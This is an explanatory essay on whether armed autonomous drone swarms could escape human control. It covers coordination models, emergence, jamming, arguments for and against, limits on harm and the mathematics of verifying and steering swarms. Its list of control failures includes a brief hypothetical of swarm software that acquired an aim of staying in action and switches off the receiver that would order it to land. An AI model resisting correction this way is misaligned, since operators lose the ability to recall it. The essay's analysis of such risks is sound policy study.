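# Could Autonomous Drone Swarms Get Out of Human Control? The Arguments and the Evidence

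## What a drone swarm is, and what losing control of one means

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that communicate and coordinate towards a common goal. The vehicles may fly, drive, float or dive, and they may carry cameras, radio jammers or explosives. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) reports that at least eleven states had announced military research on swarms by 2021. Some swarms have already flown in war. Some academics, campaigners and governments fear that armed drones coordinating among themselves could attack unintended targets and that nobody could call them off. The debate is often muddled because people use "swarm" for almost any large number of drones and "out of control" for several different failures.

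### Swarms and their lookalikes

Drones form a swarm by coordinating with one another. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines a swarm as a set of robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Experts disagree on the minimum size, with some accepting two robots and others wanting at least forty.

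A salvo fails this test. If a crew launches fifty drones at an airfield and each one flies to its own coordinates, losing ten doesn't change how the other forty fly. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) suggests the term "proto-swarm" for such attacks. A hundred drones with a hundred pilots also fail the test, because only the pilots coordinate with each other. Most light shows fail as well. Intel flew 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded each one and the drones made no decisions.

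Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that an observer who does not know the algorithms will struggle to tell a swarm from a large group of robots that do not respond to one another. A manufacturer's video of drones flying in formation is therefore weak evidence that they are a swarm.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sorts coordination into four models, from most to least centralised. Suppose twelve drones have to search a valley for a mobile missile launcher.

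In a swarm with a central leader, one drone collects what the other eleven detect and assigns each of them its next patch of ground. Air traffic control is similar, with every instruction passing through one centre and pilots carrying them out. A central planner can reach a good-enough plan quickly, and people can roughly predict what the group will do. But the arrangement needs a lot of radio capacity, and an enemy who destroys the leader cripples the group. Designers can reduce that weakness by having another suitably equipped drone take over if the leader stops transmitting, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest.

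In a hierarchy, three of the twelve drones act as squad leaders, and each directs three others in its own part of the valley. Losing one leader disrupts only one squad, and no drone has to communicate with all the others. But orders have to pass down through the layers, and the delay grows with the size of the group.

A swarm that coordinates by consensus has no leader. If one drone's camera spots the launcher, every drone broadcasts a number, perhaps its distance from the target plus a penalty for a low battery. All twelve apply the same rule, which is that the drone with the lowest number goes. Engineers call this an auction, and other versions use votes. The bids and votes are short messages containing numbers, so they can be sent over a poor radio link, and there is no leader for an enemy to shoot down. But each drone works from local information, as Verbruggen notes, and a leaderless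 group may need several rounds to arrive at the best answer.

Emergent coordination can work without messages. Each drone flies up the valley and keeps 200 metres from any other drone its camera can see. The twelve drones spread out into a moving line and sweep the ground, though none has an instruction to form a line. Because the drones only watch one another, an enemy has no radio traffic between them to jam. But people may not be able to predict what a particular drone will do.

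A group that coordinates by consensus or by emergence is a decentralised swarm. It has no leader or central planner, and its members decide what to do using local information. Many roboticists would call only these groups swarms, but policy writers usually include centralised groups too.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli ranked several swarm designs on five attributes, including predictability, resilience and the operator's influence during the mission. The ranking is a reasoned judgement based on interviews and reading rather than measurements. No design came out best on all five attributes. Broadly, the simpler and more centralised designs were easier to predict but also easier to break. One exception is a swarm in which every drone carries a playbook, a set of pre-programmed group tactics from which an operator chooses. Such a swarm has no single point of failure and still behaves fairly predictably,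 until it meets a situation that none of the tactics covers. Real swarms will probably mix methods, for example by using consensus to share data and a leader to choose the route.

### Emergence, in three rules

Emergent behaviour is a pattern of the whole group that arises from interactions and is not written into any single member. The classic demonstration comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without drawing a path for each one. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in falling order of priority:

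1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Try to match their speed and heading.
3. Try to stay close to them.

A boid at the left edge of the flock has all its neighbours on its right, so the third rule draws it inwards. As it gets close to them, the first rule pushes it back out. When its neighbours turn, the second rule turns it too, which affects the boids next to it, and the turn spreads through the flock. No boid leads the flock, though it looks as if one does. Each boid responds only to its own surroundings, and no line of the program describes a flock.

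The method made simulations hard to predict. Reynolds enjoyed not knowing how one would unfold, but less so as deadlines approached, when he complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" He was joking, since the boids only followed their three rules at every step. But he knew every rule in the program and still could not foresee the outcome. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether surprises of that kind would be dangerous in an armed swarm or merely a nuisance that testing can remove.

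### Why armed forces want them

Military swarming began as an idea about people. In *Swarming and the Future of Conflict*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2000), two analysts at RAND, an American research institute that works for the Pentagon, proposed it as a doctrine. They described four ways of fighting: the chaotic melee, the massing of force, manoeuvre, and swarming, in which small, dispersed units strike from all directions, scatter and strike again. Their examples included Mongol horsemen, the English ships that harried the Spanish Armada in 1588 and the German U-boat packs of the Second World War. Three years later, in *Swarming*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (2003) complained that some people associated the idea too narrowly with autonomous machines. The term is now used mainly for machines. The US Air Force had already announced a swarm of small attack drones in 1998, but dropped it after a few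 years and several test flights. Interest revived in the 2010s, and Scharre (2014), in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that cooperating robots would bring greater mass, coordination, intelligence and speed to the battlefield.

The most obvious attraction of drone swarms is their numbers. Modern aircraft and missiles have become so expensive that most countries can field only a few, but cheap drones would let them field many and accept losses.

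Swarms could also need fewer staff. Keeping one Predator, a large American drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. An expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed compared this with a swarm that needs one. That understates the staff a swarm needs, since somebody would still have to charge, load and repair the drones. But one operator cannot fly a hundred drones by hand, so the saving depends on the drones flying themselves. When the US Air Force prepared to test 103 small Perdix drones, which it released from combat aircraft in 2016, planners first asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones worked out their paths in the air, so no such plans could exist, and the planners had to settle for a "box", a volume of sky in which the swarm had to stay.

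The third attraction is resistance to jamming, and it bears most directly on control. An enemy can flood the radio channel with noise and cut a drone's connection to its operator, a state called lost link. A drone that depends on its operator for every decision can then only circle, go home or crash. To carry on with the mission, it needs onboard software that makes the decisions the operator would have made. In the original doctrine, Arquilla and Ronfeldt thought swarming would depend completely on robust, rapid communications, but much of the present interest in drone swarms comes from the expectation that communications will fail.

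Designers could still leave the decision to fire with humans by letting a jammed swarm fly and search while its weapons stay locked. But an enemy could then disarm the swarm with a jammer, and a commander in a hard fight will want one that jamming can't disarm. Verbruggen sees a similar trade-off between military usefulness and human control. Decentralised swarms withstand disruption best, but they are less predictable, which makes them harder for humans to control. Cheap drones make large swarms possible, but their poorer sensors and processors also make human control harder.

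### In, on and out of the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as typical of the standard view. It covers landmines and some missile interceptors, and it doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A weapon can still count as autonomous if a person chose the type of target beforehand, according to the draft text of a United Nations expert group on these weapons (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025). The person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

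An operator can be in, on or out of the decision loop. An operator in the loop must approve each attack. An operator on the loop can watch and stop attacks that the weapon would otherwise carry out. An operator out of the loop has no part after launch. Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous in the last two cases, even though an operator on the loop can stop its attacks.

Drone swarms and autonomous weapons only partly overlap. A swarm that maps a forest, for example, has no weapons. An armed swarm can fly itself and still keep a person in the loop if an operator picks the target and authorises the attack, while the software works out which drone is nearest and has a suitable warhead. Many critics want more than human authorisation. They ask for meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must understand, direct and answer for a weapon's use of force. Even its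 supporters disagree about what it would require in practice.

### Five kinds of lost control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on the subject seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they add that it comes in levels. This helps with swarms, because nobody steers the drones in a swarm one by one. An operator who cannot steer a particular drone has lost nothing that matters if the swarm searches the right valley and comes back when ordered. The failures worth worrying about affect the mission as a whole. They come in five kinds, described here with invented examples.

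- Malfunction: the system acts against orders because of a fault, a design error or a mistaken command. A software error transposes two digits of a map reference, and the swarm attacks a village instead of an ammunition depot.
- Loss of recall: operators can no longer stop or redirect the swarm. Headquarters learns that the enemy unit has surrendered, but jamming has cut off every drone and the attack goes ahead.
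- Nominal control: a person formally decides but lacks the time or information to judge. An operator receives forty requests to strike in two minutes, each with one blurred picture, and approves them all.
- Runaway interaction: opposing automated systems provoke each other faster than people can intervene. Two patrolling swarms meet at a border, the software of one classifies a sharp turn by the other as an attack, and both are firing before either headquarters has looked at a screen.
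- Independent goals: the system pursues aims nobody gave it and resists correction. Software that has acquired an aim of staying in action during its training switches off the receiver that would bring the order to land.

Of these five kinds of lost control, only independent goals require advanced AI. The other four need no more than a timer, a sensor and a rule, which fits Chin and colleagues' observation that people can lose control through systems far short of superintelligence. Losing control is not always unacceptable, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or so, roughly where the gunner aimed it, whereas a swarm that can't be recalled may search for an hour over ground that civilians have entered since the launch. How bad the loss is depends on how long the swarm can fly, how far it can roam and how much choice of target its software has.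 Failures can also compound. If the link is down, a fault that an operator would have stopped in seconds runs its full course.

People often count two other dangers as loss of control. First, an enemy might seize a swarm by hacking it, or mislead it with false navigation signals. Scharre thinks an enemy could capture some members of a decentralised swarm but not the whole swarm, because there is no central controller to take over. Second, the owner might use the swarm for murder. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them too.

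Hijacking and deliberate misuse could kill as many people as any malfunction, but they are a different problem because a human still controls the weapon. When someone hijacks a swarm, control passes from its owner to the hijacker. When a government or a gang sends a swarm to massacre civilians, the swarm does what its operator wants. Encryption helps against hijacking, and export controls and criminal law help against deliberate massacres, but none of these would correct a bad map reference. The distinction is less clear when an attacker disrupts a swarm without managing to steer it. Nobody controls the swarm then, so the case belongs with malfunction or loss of recall, even though an attacker caused it.

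## The case that swarms could escape human control, and the case against

Three writers supply most of the argument that armed swarms could escape human control. Verbruggen draws on the engineering literature about controlling groups of robots, and Hälterlein, a media scholar, on the theory of complex systems. Sharkey (2020), in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, writes as a roboticist who helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against such weapons. Put together, their claims form a chain:

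1. Jamming pushes armed forces towards decentralised swarms, which can fight on without their operators.
2. Nobody can fully predict what such a group will do from the rules its members follow.
3. When the group goes wrong, people can't correct it in time.
4. The drones carry weapons and run the same software, so one error can repeat across many of them.
5. Sooner or later, therefore, a swarm will do grave harm that nobody ordered.

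Only Sharkey comes close to stating the conclusion this strongly. Verbruggen writes of a higher chance of unwanted outcomes, and Hälterlein of a risk that neither supervision nor programming can eliminate. There are several replies, and each disputes a different step in the argument.

### Jamming and the pull towards autonomy

A jammed drone that can decide nothing for itself is useless, so armies have a reason to let drones decide more. Radio jamming has been the most important defence against drones in Ukraine, and it has led to drones that rely less on radio. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, compares this process to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. For about $500, a manufacturer can add a module that lets a drone keep chasing its target by sight after the radio link fails.

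But armies can also counter jamming while keeping a human in control. Some drones now unspool a fibre-optic cable up to 40 kilometres long, which no jammer can interfere with. Each cable connects one pilot to one drone, so it doesn't help an army that wants a single operator to run a hundred. According to Choussat, human pilots still direct most small attack drones in Ukraine, and software takes over only for the last part of the flight, if at all. Only people can reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, and making that distinction gets harder when drones have to work together.

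An autonomous swarm need not be decentralised. A swarm with a lead drone can keep operating without contact with headquarters as long as its members can still communicate with one another. Verbruggen expects most battlefield operators to use playbooks, which leave the swarm much less freedom than pure emergence does.

Commanders also have selfish reasons to want weapons they can control. A swarm that wanders off wastes its ammunition and may fly back over its own side's troops. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires controls that show operators the state of the system and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, as quoted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023). Even Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who played a leading role in persuading the Pentagon of the value of swarming, doubted that military swarms should be fully autonomous.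 They wrote that someone had to keep "topsight", an overview of the whole battle.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because making a swarm more obedient can make it less adaptable. Hälterlein quotes Major John Schmitt, who led the 1990s rewrite of the US Marine Corps's command manual, as saying that the aim was to keep an organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'", because it adapts best there. Schmitt was speaking about organisations of people, but Hälterlein finds the same thinking in current plans for swarms, whose designers worry that too much interference would destroy the swarms' adaptability. A peacetime procurement office will probably choose the obedient design, but an army that is losing a war might not.

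There is good evidence that jamming pushes armies to let drones act without a radio link. It could plausibly push them further, towards leaderless swarms, but this is much less certain, and armies can resist that pressure.

### Predicting the group from its members

Engineers can usually predict how an ordinary machine will behave from its parts. In a swarm, the drones respond to one another, so a small change in one may fade away or redirect the whole group. Hälterlein writes that unexpected behavior can arise among the drones, from the operator's instructions, or from surroundings the designers never imagined. Even in a computer simulation, where breakdowns and wind occur only if someone programs them, the same scenario can end in drastically different ways if the swarm starts from a different state. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has said that it would be hard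 to know in advance whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

Verbruggen explains that an engineer can verify that every drone follows its rules without verifying anything about how the group behaves. Engineers usually find a swarm's rules by trial and error, adjusting them until the desired pattern appears, and they mostly test in simulations or controlled laboratories. When a large swarm misbehaves, they may be unable to recreate the error. Still, Verbruggen writes that verifying a whole swarm is not fundamentally impossible and that researchers may yet solve the problem.

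A swarm's effects can also be limited even if its detailed behavior is unpredictable. Suppose every drone has a rule, which no other rule can override, that keeps its warhead locked outside a certain rectangle on the map. Whatever pattern the swarm forms, it can't attack anything outside the rectangle, because its only weapons are those of its drones. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who similarly says that designers give such weapons an array of preset constraints and that nobody simply tells them to eliminate the enemy.

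This works for limits that each drone can keep by itself, but some limits apply to the whole group. A drone can obey "No more than two drones may attack the same building" only if it knows what the others are doing, and jamming may prevent that. Even the rectangle depends on the drone knowing where it is, and Sharkey points out that a false satellite signal can make it lose its way. Locking the warhead outside the rectangle also does nothing to protect people inside it, such as an ambulance crew.

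The claim that swarms are unpredictable is therefore only partly right. Nobody can predict which drone will strike which target or when, but people can predict a good deal about where strikes will fall and how many there will be, provided the limits are built into each drone and its sensors work. Hälterlein is right that programming can't eliminate unintended attacks, but it can reduce the area where they can happen.

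### Klare's "group-mind"

The peace researcher Michael Klare makes a much bolder claim. In *Imagine Killer AI Robots in Gaza, in the Donbas* (2024), he imagines a swarm ordered to destroy every enemy radar and missile battery in an area, but not told how. The drones work out their tactics together, which is ordinary emergence. Such drones would normally have a failsafe that sends them back to base when they lose contact, but Klare wonders whether the "group-mind" might override it and act on its own. It might keep fighting past its limits and even provoke a nuclear war, or turn on its own side like Skynet, the rebellious computer network in the *Terminator* films. He puts most of this as questions, but he ends by warning of a risk to humanity's existence.

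Klare conflates two meanings of "emergent behaviour": a pattern of movement that nobody specified, and a new aim strong enough to override an order. Reynolds's simulated birds produced many such patterns, but their flocks never developed an aim or dropped any of their three rules. Sharkey, who wants these weapons banned, says they are not self-aware "Terminator" robots conspiring to take over.

A swarm could still defeat its own failsafe without any group mind. Suppose each drone has two rules: fly home if you lose contact with headquarters, and stay within 200 metres of your neighbours. A careless designer ranks the second above the first. If the enemy then jams half the valley, the drones there should go home, but they stay because their neighbours still have a signal and are staying. Each drone has followed its program exactly, though to a watching officer it would look as if the swarm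 had overruled its orders. By the distinctions used so far, this is a dangerous malfunction, and a programmer can fix it by swapping two lines.

Heller relies on the same point when he insists that autonomous weapons execute the rules people gave them. The point is weaker for software that learns from examples, since nobody writes its rules line by line. Such software could perhaps develop aims of its own, but that depends on how people train it and has little to do with whether the drones fly in a swarm. Klare's version of the argument requires the software to have such aims, which emergence doesn't establish.

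### Stepping in before the strike

An operator can influence a swarm mostly by indirect means because, as Verbruggen notes, only the individual drones physically exist. The operator can switch to another pre-programmed tactic, change a setting such as the minimum distance between drones, steer one drone and let the rest react, or place virtual beacons on the map that attract or repel drones. After any of these, the swarm needs time to rearrange itself.

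An order given at the wrong moment can make a swarm's behavior worse. When a swarm has partly broken up, repeated commands to regroup may scatter it further, and operators sometimes do best to leave it alone until it has settled. Engineers call this "neglect benevolence", and it runs against the instinct to intervene when something goes wrong. Verbruggen also cites researchers who doubt that operators could always abort the mission of a swarm that was behaving dangerously.

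People are also slow to make decisions. Sharkey says psychological research shows that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. If a drone flying at 15 metres per second detects its target from 500 metres away, the operator has only 33 seconds before it arrives. If the enemy is jamming the link, the operator cannot intervene at all. Sharkey adds that jamming could also break the coordination between the drones and make the swarm "run out of control".

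This part of the argument has a gap, because most of the difficulties Verbruggen describes concern steering a swarm, not stopping it. An operator who steers a swarm has to foresee how the whole group will respond. Stopping it from shooting is simpler, because each drone only has to receive a signal that locks its warhead, and it can do that whatever its neighbours are doing. The drones may then mill about uselessly, but that is better than an attack.

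Disarming a swarm doesn't always require a signal. A designer can give every drone a timer that disarms it after, say, ten minutes without contact. The timer works even under the heaviest jamming, though commanders may refuse a weapon that a jammer can disarm. Whether people keep control therefore depends in large part on which risk armies choose to accept. People will be unable to step in if an army has bought a swarm that keeps fighting through jamming and has no such timer. Unfortunately, this is the kind of swarm that jamming most encourages armies to buy.

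### One fault in fifty weapons

Sharkey mentions an experiment in which researchers misled a self-driving car into swerving towards oncoming traffic by adding a few dots or lines to a road sign, too subtle for people to notice. He suggests similar tricks might lead a weapon to mistake a hot dog stand for a tank. If one tired gunner makes a mistake like that, the gunner in the next vehicle may not, but fifty drones with the same software will probably all make it.

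Voting among the drones can correct a fault in one of them, such as a dirty lens, but it offers little protection against an error they all share. If all fifty learned to recognise tanks from the same poor set of photographs, they will vote unanimously for the same wrong answer. Coordination can limit the damage in another way, since an auction would send only one drone at each supposed tank, but the swarm would then go on to attack the next object it mistook for a tank.

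A swarm of cheap, identical drones runs copies of the same program, so the drones share its faults. No reply fully refutes this premise, although armies could give the drones different software, at some cost, and the drones would see a target from different angles. The better reply concerns how much harm the drones can do.

### A limit on the harm

Take 50 drones that carry one explosive charge each and can fly for 30 minutes at 15 metres per second. Thirty minutes is 1,800 seconds, so in still air a drone can travel at most 1,800 × 15 = 27,000 metres. However badly the software fails, the swarm can make at most 50 strikes, all of them within 27 kilometres of the launch point. In general:

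- most strikes = number of drones × charges per drone
- greatest distance = speed × flying time

The battery limit does not depend on software. Emergent behaviour cannot recharge a battery or make it last longer, so this limit is the strongest single reply to the idea of a swarm that attacks indefinitely. The example also assumes a longer flight time than is usual for present-day weapons. According to Choussat, a small attack drone with a payload usually flies for only about 15 minutes, which at the same speed would halve the distance to 13.5 kilometres.

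The limit is only partly reassuring. A circle with a radius of 27 kilometres covers about 2,290 square kilometres, considerably more than Greater London, and a steady tailwind of 5 metres per second would add 9 kilometres to the range. Fifty strikes could also kill more than fifty people, because one charge might land in a crowd or a fuel store. The calculation also leaves out the other side's response.

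Designers can also loosen the limit. Choussat describes drones that would perch in a dark corner and wait for days or weeks, running a tiny sensor every few seconds. He also expects larger aircraft or missiles to carry small drones close to their targets. Machines could take over the reloading, too. The table illustrates each change with invented figures.

| Change to the 50-drone swarm | Most strikes | Greatest distance from launch | How long it stays dangerous |
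|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 27 km | 30 minutes |
| Drones perch and wait for two weeks | 50 | 27 km | Two weeks |
| A carrier aircraft releases them 300 km away | 50 | 327 km | 30 minutes after release |
| Drones drop their charges and return, and machines reload them nine times | 500 | 13.5 km, or 27 km on a last one-way flight | Five hours of flying, plus reloading |

Perching weakens the original reassurance the most. The number of strikes stays the same, but a swarm that lasts for two weeks can still be active after the reason for launching it has gone. If the two sides sign a ceasefire on the third day, a drone waiting in a stairwell could still attack, like a landmine left behind after the fighting, unless someone recalls it. The ability to recall the swarm therefore matters far more than it did when the drones would have run out of power within hours.

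Resupply by machines would matter even more, because a swarm could then keep attacking until the ammunition store ran out. Parts of the supply chain already exist. Sharkey mentions the X-47B, an unmanned American jet that can refuel in the air. But as long as a person has to fit the warheads, that person can notice that something has gone wrong and stop. Armies that want to limit the harm therefore have a good reason to leave that job to people, even though it is dull.

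### Older weapons and human soldiers

Another reply is that armies have for generations launched attacks without choosing each target, though critics treat the practice as new. According to CNAS (2021), the first mass-produced American weapon that could find its own target was a torpedo nicknamed "Fido", which entered combat in May 1943. An aircraft dropped it into the sea, where it listened for a German submarine and homed in on it. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, gives later examples. A helicopter crew that hears something on sonar can drop a Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, and it will go after any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, waited in deep water until it detected the acoustic signature of a Soviet submarine, then launched a torpedo. Heller adds that soldiers have long fired barrages into an area without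 aiming at anyone in particular.

In each case the person who launched the weapon or gave the order didn't know exactly what it would hit. Heller concludes that the humans who set the targeting rules have made the decision to kill. If he is right, a commander hasn't lost control merely because the weapon picks the particular target.

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who both belong to Sharkey's arms control committee, answered Heller in the same journal in 2025. They accept that the history matters but deny that the old torpedoes are comparable to the weapons that worry critics, which will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters and with far more autonomy. They have a point, because a swarm over a town has to distinguish targets from other people, while a homing torpedo looks for a large metal object where hardly anybody lives. CAPTOR mines also differed from a swarm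 in that one going off didn't change what the next would do.

Heller's argument is also more about responsibility than prediction. He quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who writes that such a machine is still following its programming even if nobody could have foreseen what it did. That may be what matters to a court deciding who is responsible for an attack, but it doesn't make the people under the swarm any safer, because a human can be responsible for an attack without having had the power to stop it.

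Heller's other reply, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), is harder to dismiss. All weapons fail and all soldiers make mistakes, he argues, so the right question is whether a machine would comply with the law of war at least as well as the people it replaces. He notes that frightened and exhausted soldiers shoot the wrong people and that no exercise can prepare them for real fear of death, while machines feel no fear and can train around the clock. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related argument that critics hold autonomous weapons to a standard that the law doesn't set. Heller still puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and he thinks machines may outperform soldiers fairly soon at sea and in the air but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city.

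Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller compares real humans with ideal machines. Real systems learn from limited and sometimes unsuitable data, and they become unreliable when conditions differ from their training. Their criticism of his evidence is particularly effective. One of Heller's figures for machine recognition, an accuracy of 94.78%, came from a company's own material, and another came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Heller has since agreed that such claims should be treated with considerable skepticism.

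Their own evidence has a weakness too. They describe American staff who approve up to 80 targets an hour in a "rapid staccato" of acceptances. This is an alarming example of nominal control, but it involves software that recommends targets to people, not a swarm. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one type of military AI may not apply to another. That warning also counts against drawing conclusions about swarms from Heller's torpedoes.

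A comparison of averages can hide the danger of a shared fault, a point neither side raises in this exchange. Suppose soldiers go on 100 missions and wrongly kill one civilian on each, which makes 100 deaths. A swarm of 50 drones flies the same missions and kills no civilians on 99 of them. On the other, a software error sends every drone at a different civilian, and 50 people die. The swarm has halved the death toll, so by Heller's test it is the better weapon, even though it has carried out a massacre that nobody ordered. A government might reasonably accept or refuse that trade-off, but it should understand the risk when it decides.

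Heller would like to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". For decentralised swarms, any test before use faces the problem that Verbruggen describes, because approving every drone doesn't amount to approving the group. A state that took Heller's burden of proof seriously might not yet be able to meet it for such a swarm over a town. He and his critics may disagree less about that case than the tone of their exchange suggests.

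### How much "sooner or later" proves

The final step of the argument is partly arithmetic, because almost any risk becomes a near certainty if people take it often enough. If one mission in a thousand ends in a disaster, and the missions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* missions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 missions and above 99% for 5,000.

But the calculation assumes that the risk never changes. In practice, an army whose swarm has just bombed its own headquarters will probably ground the swarm and look for the fault. If armed swarms come into wide use, some will certainly kill people nobody meant to kill, but the same calculation applies to artillery, manned aircraft and every other weapon that has killed the wrong people.

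For a fault to cause *grave* harm, many drones must share it, they must be among civilians or friendly troops, and they must keep operating long enough to use their explosive charges, with no working cut-off. A swarm designed to fight through jamming and wait for targets could meet all these conditions. A swarm over open sea that disarms itself after ten minutes without a signal need not meet any of them. The argument is therefore sound as a warning about particular designs in particular places, but not as a prediction about swarms in general.

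### Obedient swarms in the wrong hands

Choussat thinks the greater danger is a swarm that does what its owner wants. The hard part of autonomous warfare is telling soldiers from civilians, and an attacker who wants to kill civilians doesn't need to do that. Choussat argues that the other necessary capabilities, such as finding a way through a building and following a human figure, already exist or nearly do, and that a one-way killing drone for indoor use should cost no more than thousands of dollars within a few years. In the attack he imagines, a large aircraft or a smuggled shipping container scatters thousands of drones over a city. Some attack at once, while the rest hide and wait so that survivors can't go out for food and nobody can bring it to them.

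He calls such drones "slaughterbots", after the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. In the film, palm-sized drones with explosive charges hunt down politicians and students. Scharre, who had done much to popularise military swarms, published a reply in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He thought four of the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence would exist, that governments couldn't keep the drones from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks with them. Russell and three colleagues from the institute defended the film's warning in the same magazine. A central point in Russell's case is that, because the weapons need no pilots,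 a handful of people could launch any number of them.

The fighting since then has produced evidence for both sides of the argument about defence. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, which supports Scharre. But Choussat also argues that the defences that stop them would struggle in a city, where buildings block interceptors and shield drones from electromagnetic pulses, and nets can't cover everything. Either way, the dispute over the film is about people committing murder with weapons that work as intended, rather than about drones escaping human control.

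Choussat may well be right that deliberate attacks are a greater danger than accidents. A murderer would choose a crowd, bring as many drones as possible and have no wish to stop them, whereas a faulty swarm would hit whatever it mistook for a target while its owner tried to stop it. That is a good reason for governments to prioritize spending on preventing attacks, but it doesn't refute the argument about accidents, because faulty swarms would still be dangerous.

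Both dangers are also present in Choussat's own scenario. He expects swarms to appeal to rogue states partly because they are more controllable than germs or gas, since the killing would stay inside the besieged city. Battery life does limit how far the drones can travel, but they could remain a threat for weeks if they can perch that long. A government that besieged a city to force a surrender would need to be able to lift the siege afterward, which would require a radio link to thousands of hidden drones.

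## What mathematics and simulation say about predicting and steering a swarm

Engineers cannot in practice learn everything a swarm might do by checking every situation it could get into, because there are far too many. If each drone has just ten possible states, such as searching, flying home or dodging a neighbour, two drones have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states and twenty have 10²⁰. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years, even without accounting for wind, terrain or the enemy.

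Engineers call this state explosion. It is the main obstacle to model checking, in which a program goes through every state that a model of the system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated requirement. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of the field, warns that it can severely hinder such efforts. Early work on swarms could handle no more than three robots on an eight-by-eight grid, according to *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015). *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) reports a similar limit of fewer than four robots for models that stay close to the robots' real control software.

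If the drones are identical, an engineer can simplify the model by recording only how many are in each state, not which ones. Twenty drones with ten states each have 10,015,005 possible sets of counts, which a laptop can easily handle. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) lists this kind of counting as a remedy, along with symmetry reduction, which treats equivalent arrangements as one. But a count of "three drones attacking" doesn't show whether all three are attacking the same house. The choice of model can also change the answer. When the 2015 study applied symmetry reduction to swarm configurations that earlier researchers had already checked, it got different results.

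Checking one drone thoroughly is much easier than checking a swarm but, as Verbruggen warned, it doesn't certify the group. Suppose drones that meet at a crossing must give way to any drone on their right. The rule works for up to three drones, because at least one always has nothing on its right. If four arrive at once from four directions, they all wait forever. No drone has a fault, and no test with fewer than four would have found the problem. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* adds that engineers may need one method to verify each robot and another to verify the team, and that nobody is sure how best to combine the results.

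### Leading a swarm by one of its members

An operator may not need to predict every detail if the swarm goes where it should. One way to steer is to fly a single drone, the leader, and let the others react to it. Egerstedt, Martini and colleagues (2012), in *Interacting with networks*, explain when this works for followers that obey an averaging rule: each one moves towards its neighbours, and faster the farther away they are. If xᵢ is a follower's position along a line and xᵢ′ is its velocity, the rule is

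xᵢ′ = the sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all its neighbours j.

With time in seconds, a neighbour 10 metres ahead therefore adds 10 metres per second to the follower's speed.

Take three drones in a line, with the leader in the middle at position u. The followers, A and B, each have a link to the leader but not to each other:

- A′ = u − A
- B′ = u − B

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels u. The gap between the followers, d = A − B, therefore satisfies d′ = −d, so the leader's movements cannot affect it. The solution is d(t) = d(0) × e⁻ᵗ, which means a gap of 10 metres shrinks to 3.7 metres after one second and about 0.5 metres after three.

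Now put the leader at the end of the line, with a link to A only, and link A to B:

- A′ = (u − A) + (B − A)
- B′ = A − B

The operator can now choose any smooth path for B and work backwards to the path the leader must fly. The second equation gives A = B + B′, and substituting that into the first gives u = B″ + 3B′ + B. By flying a suitable path, the leader can bring both followers from any starting positions to any others.

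The leader can't make them stop there, though. To keep the followers 10 metres apart, it has to stay 20 metres ahead of A while the whole line moves at 10 metres per second. If the leader stops, the followers close up on it. A human pilot would also have to time the leader's movements correctly.

*Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* (Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, 2009) gives a general test based on the eigenvalues of the matrix form of the followers' equations. In this case, the eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of spacing die away. If two of them are equal, a single leader can't steer the whole group. The group fails the test with the leader in the middle, because both rates are 1 per second. It passes with the leader at the end, where the rates are about 0.38 and 2.62 per second.

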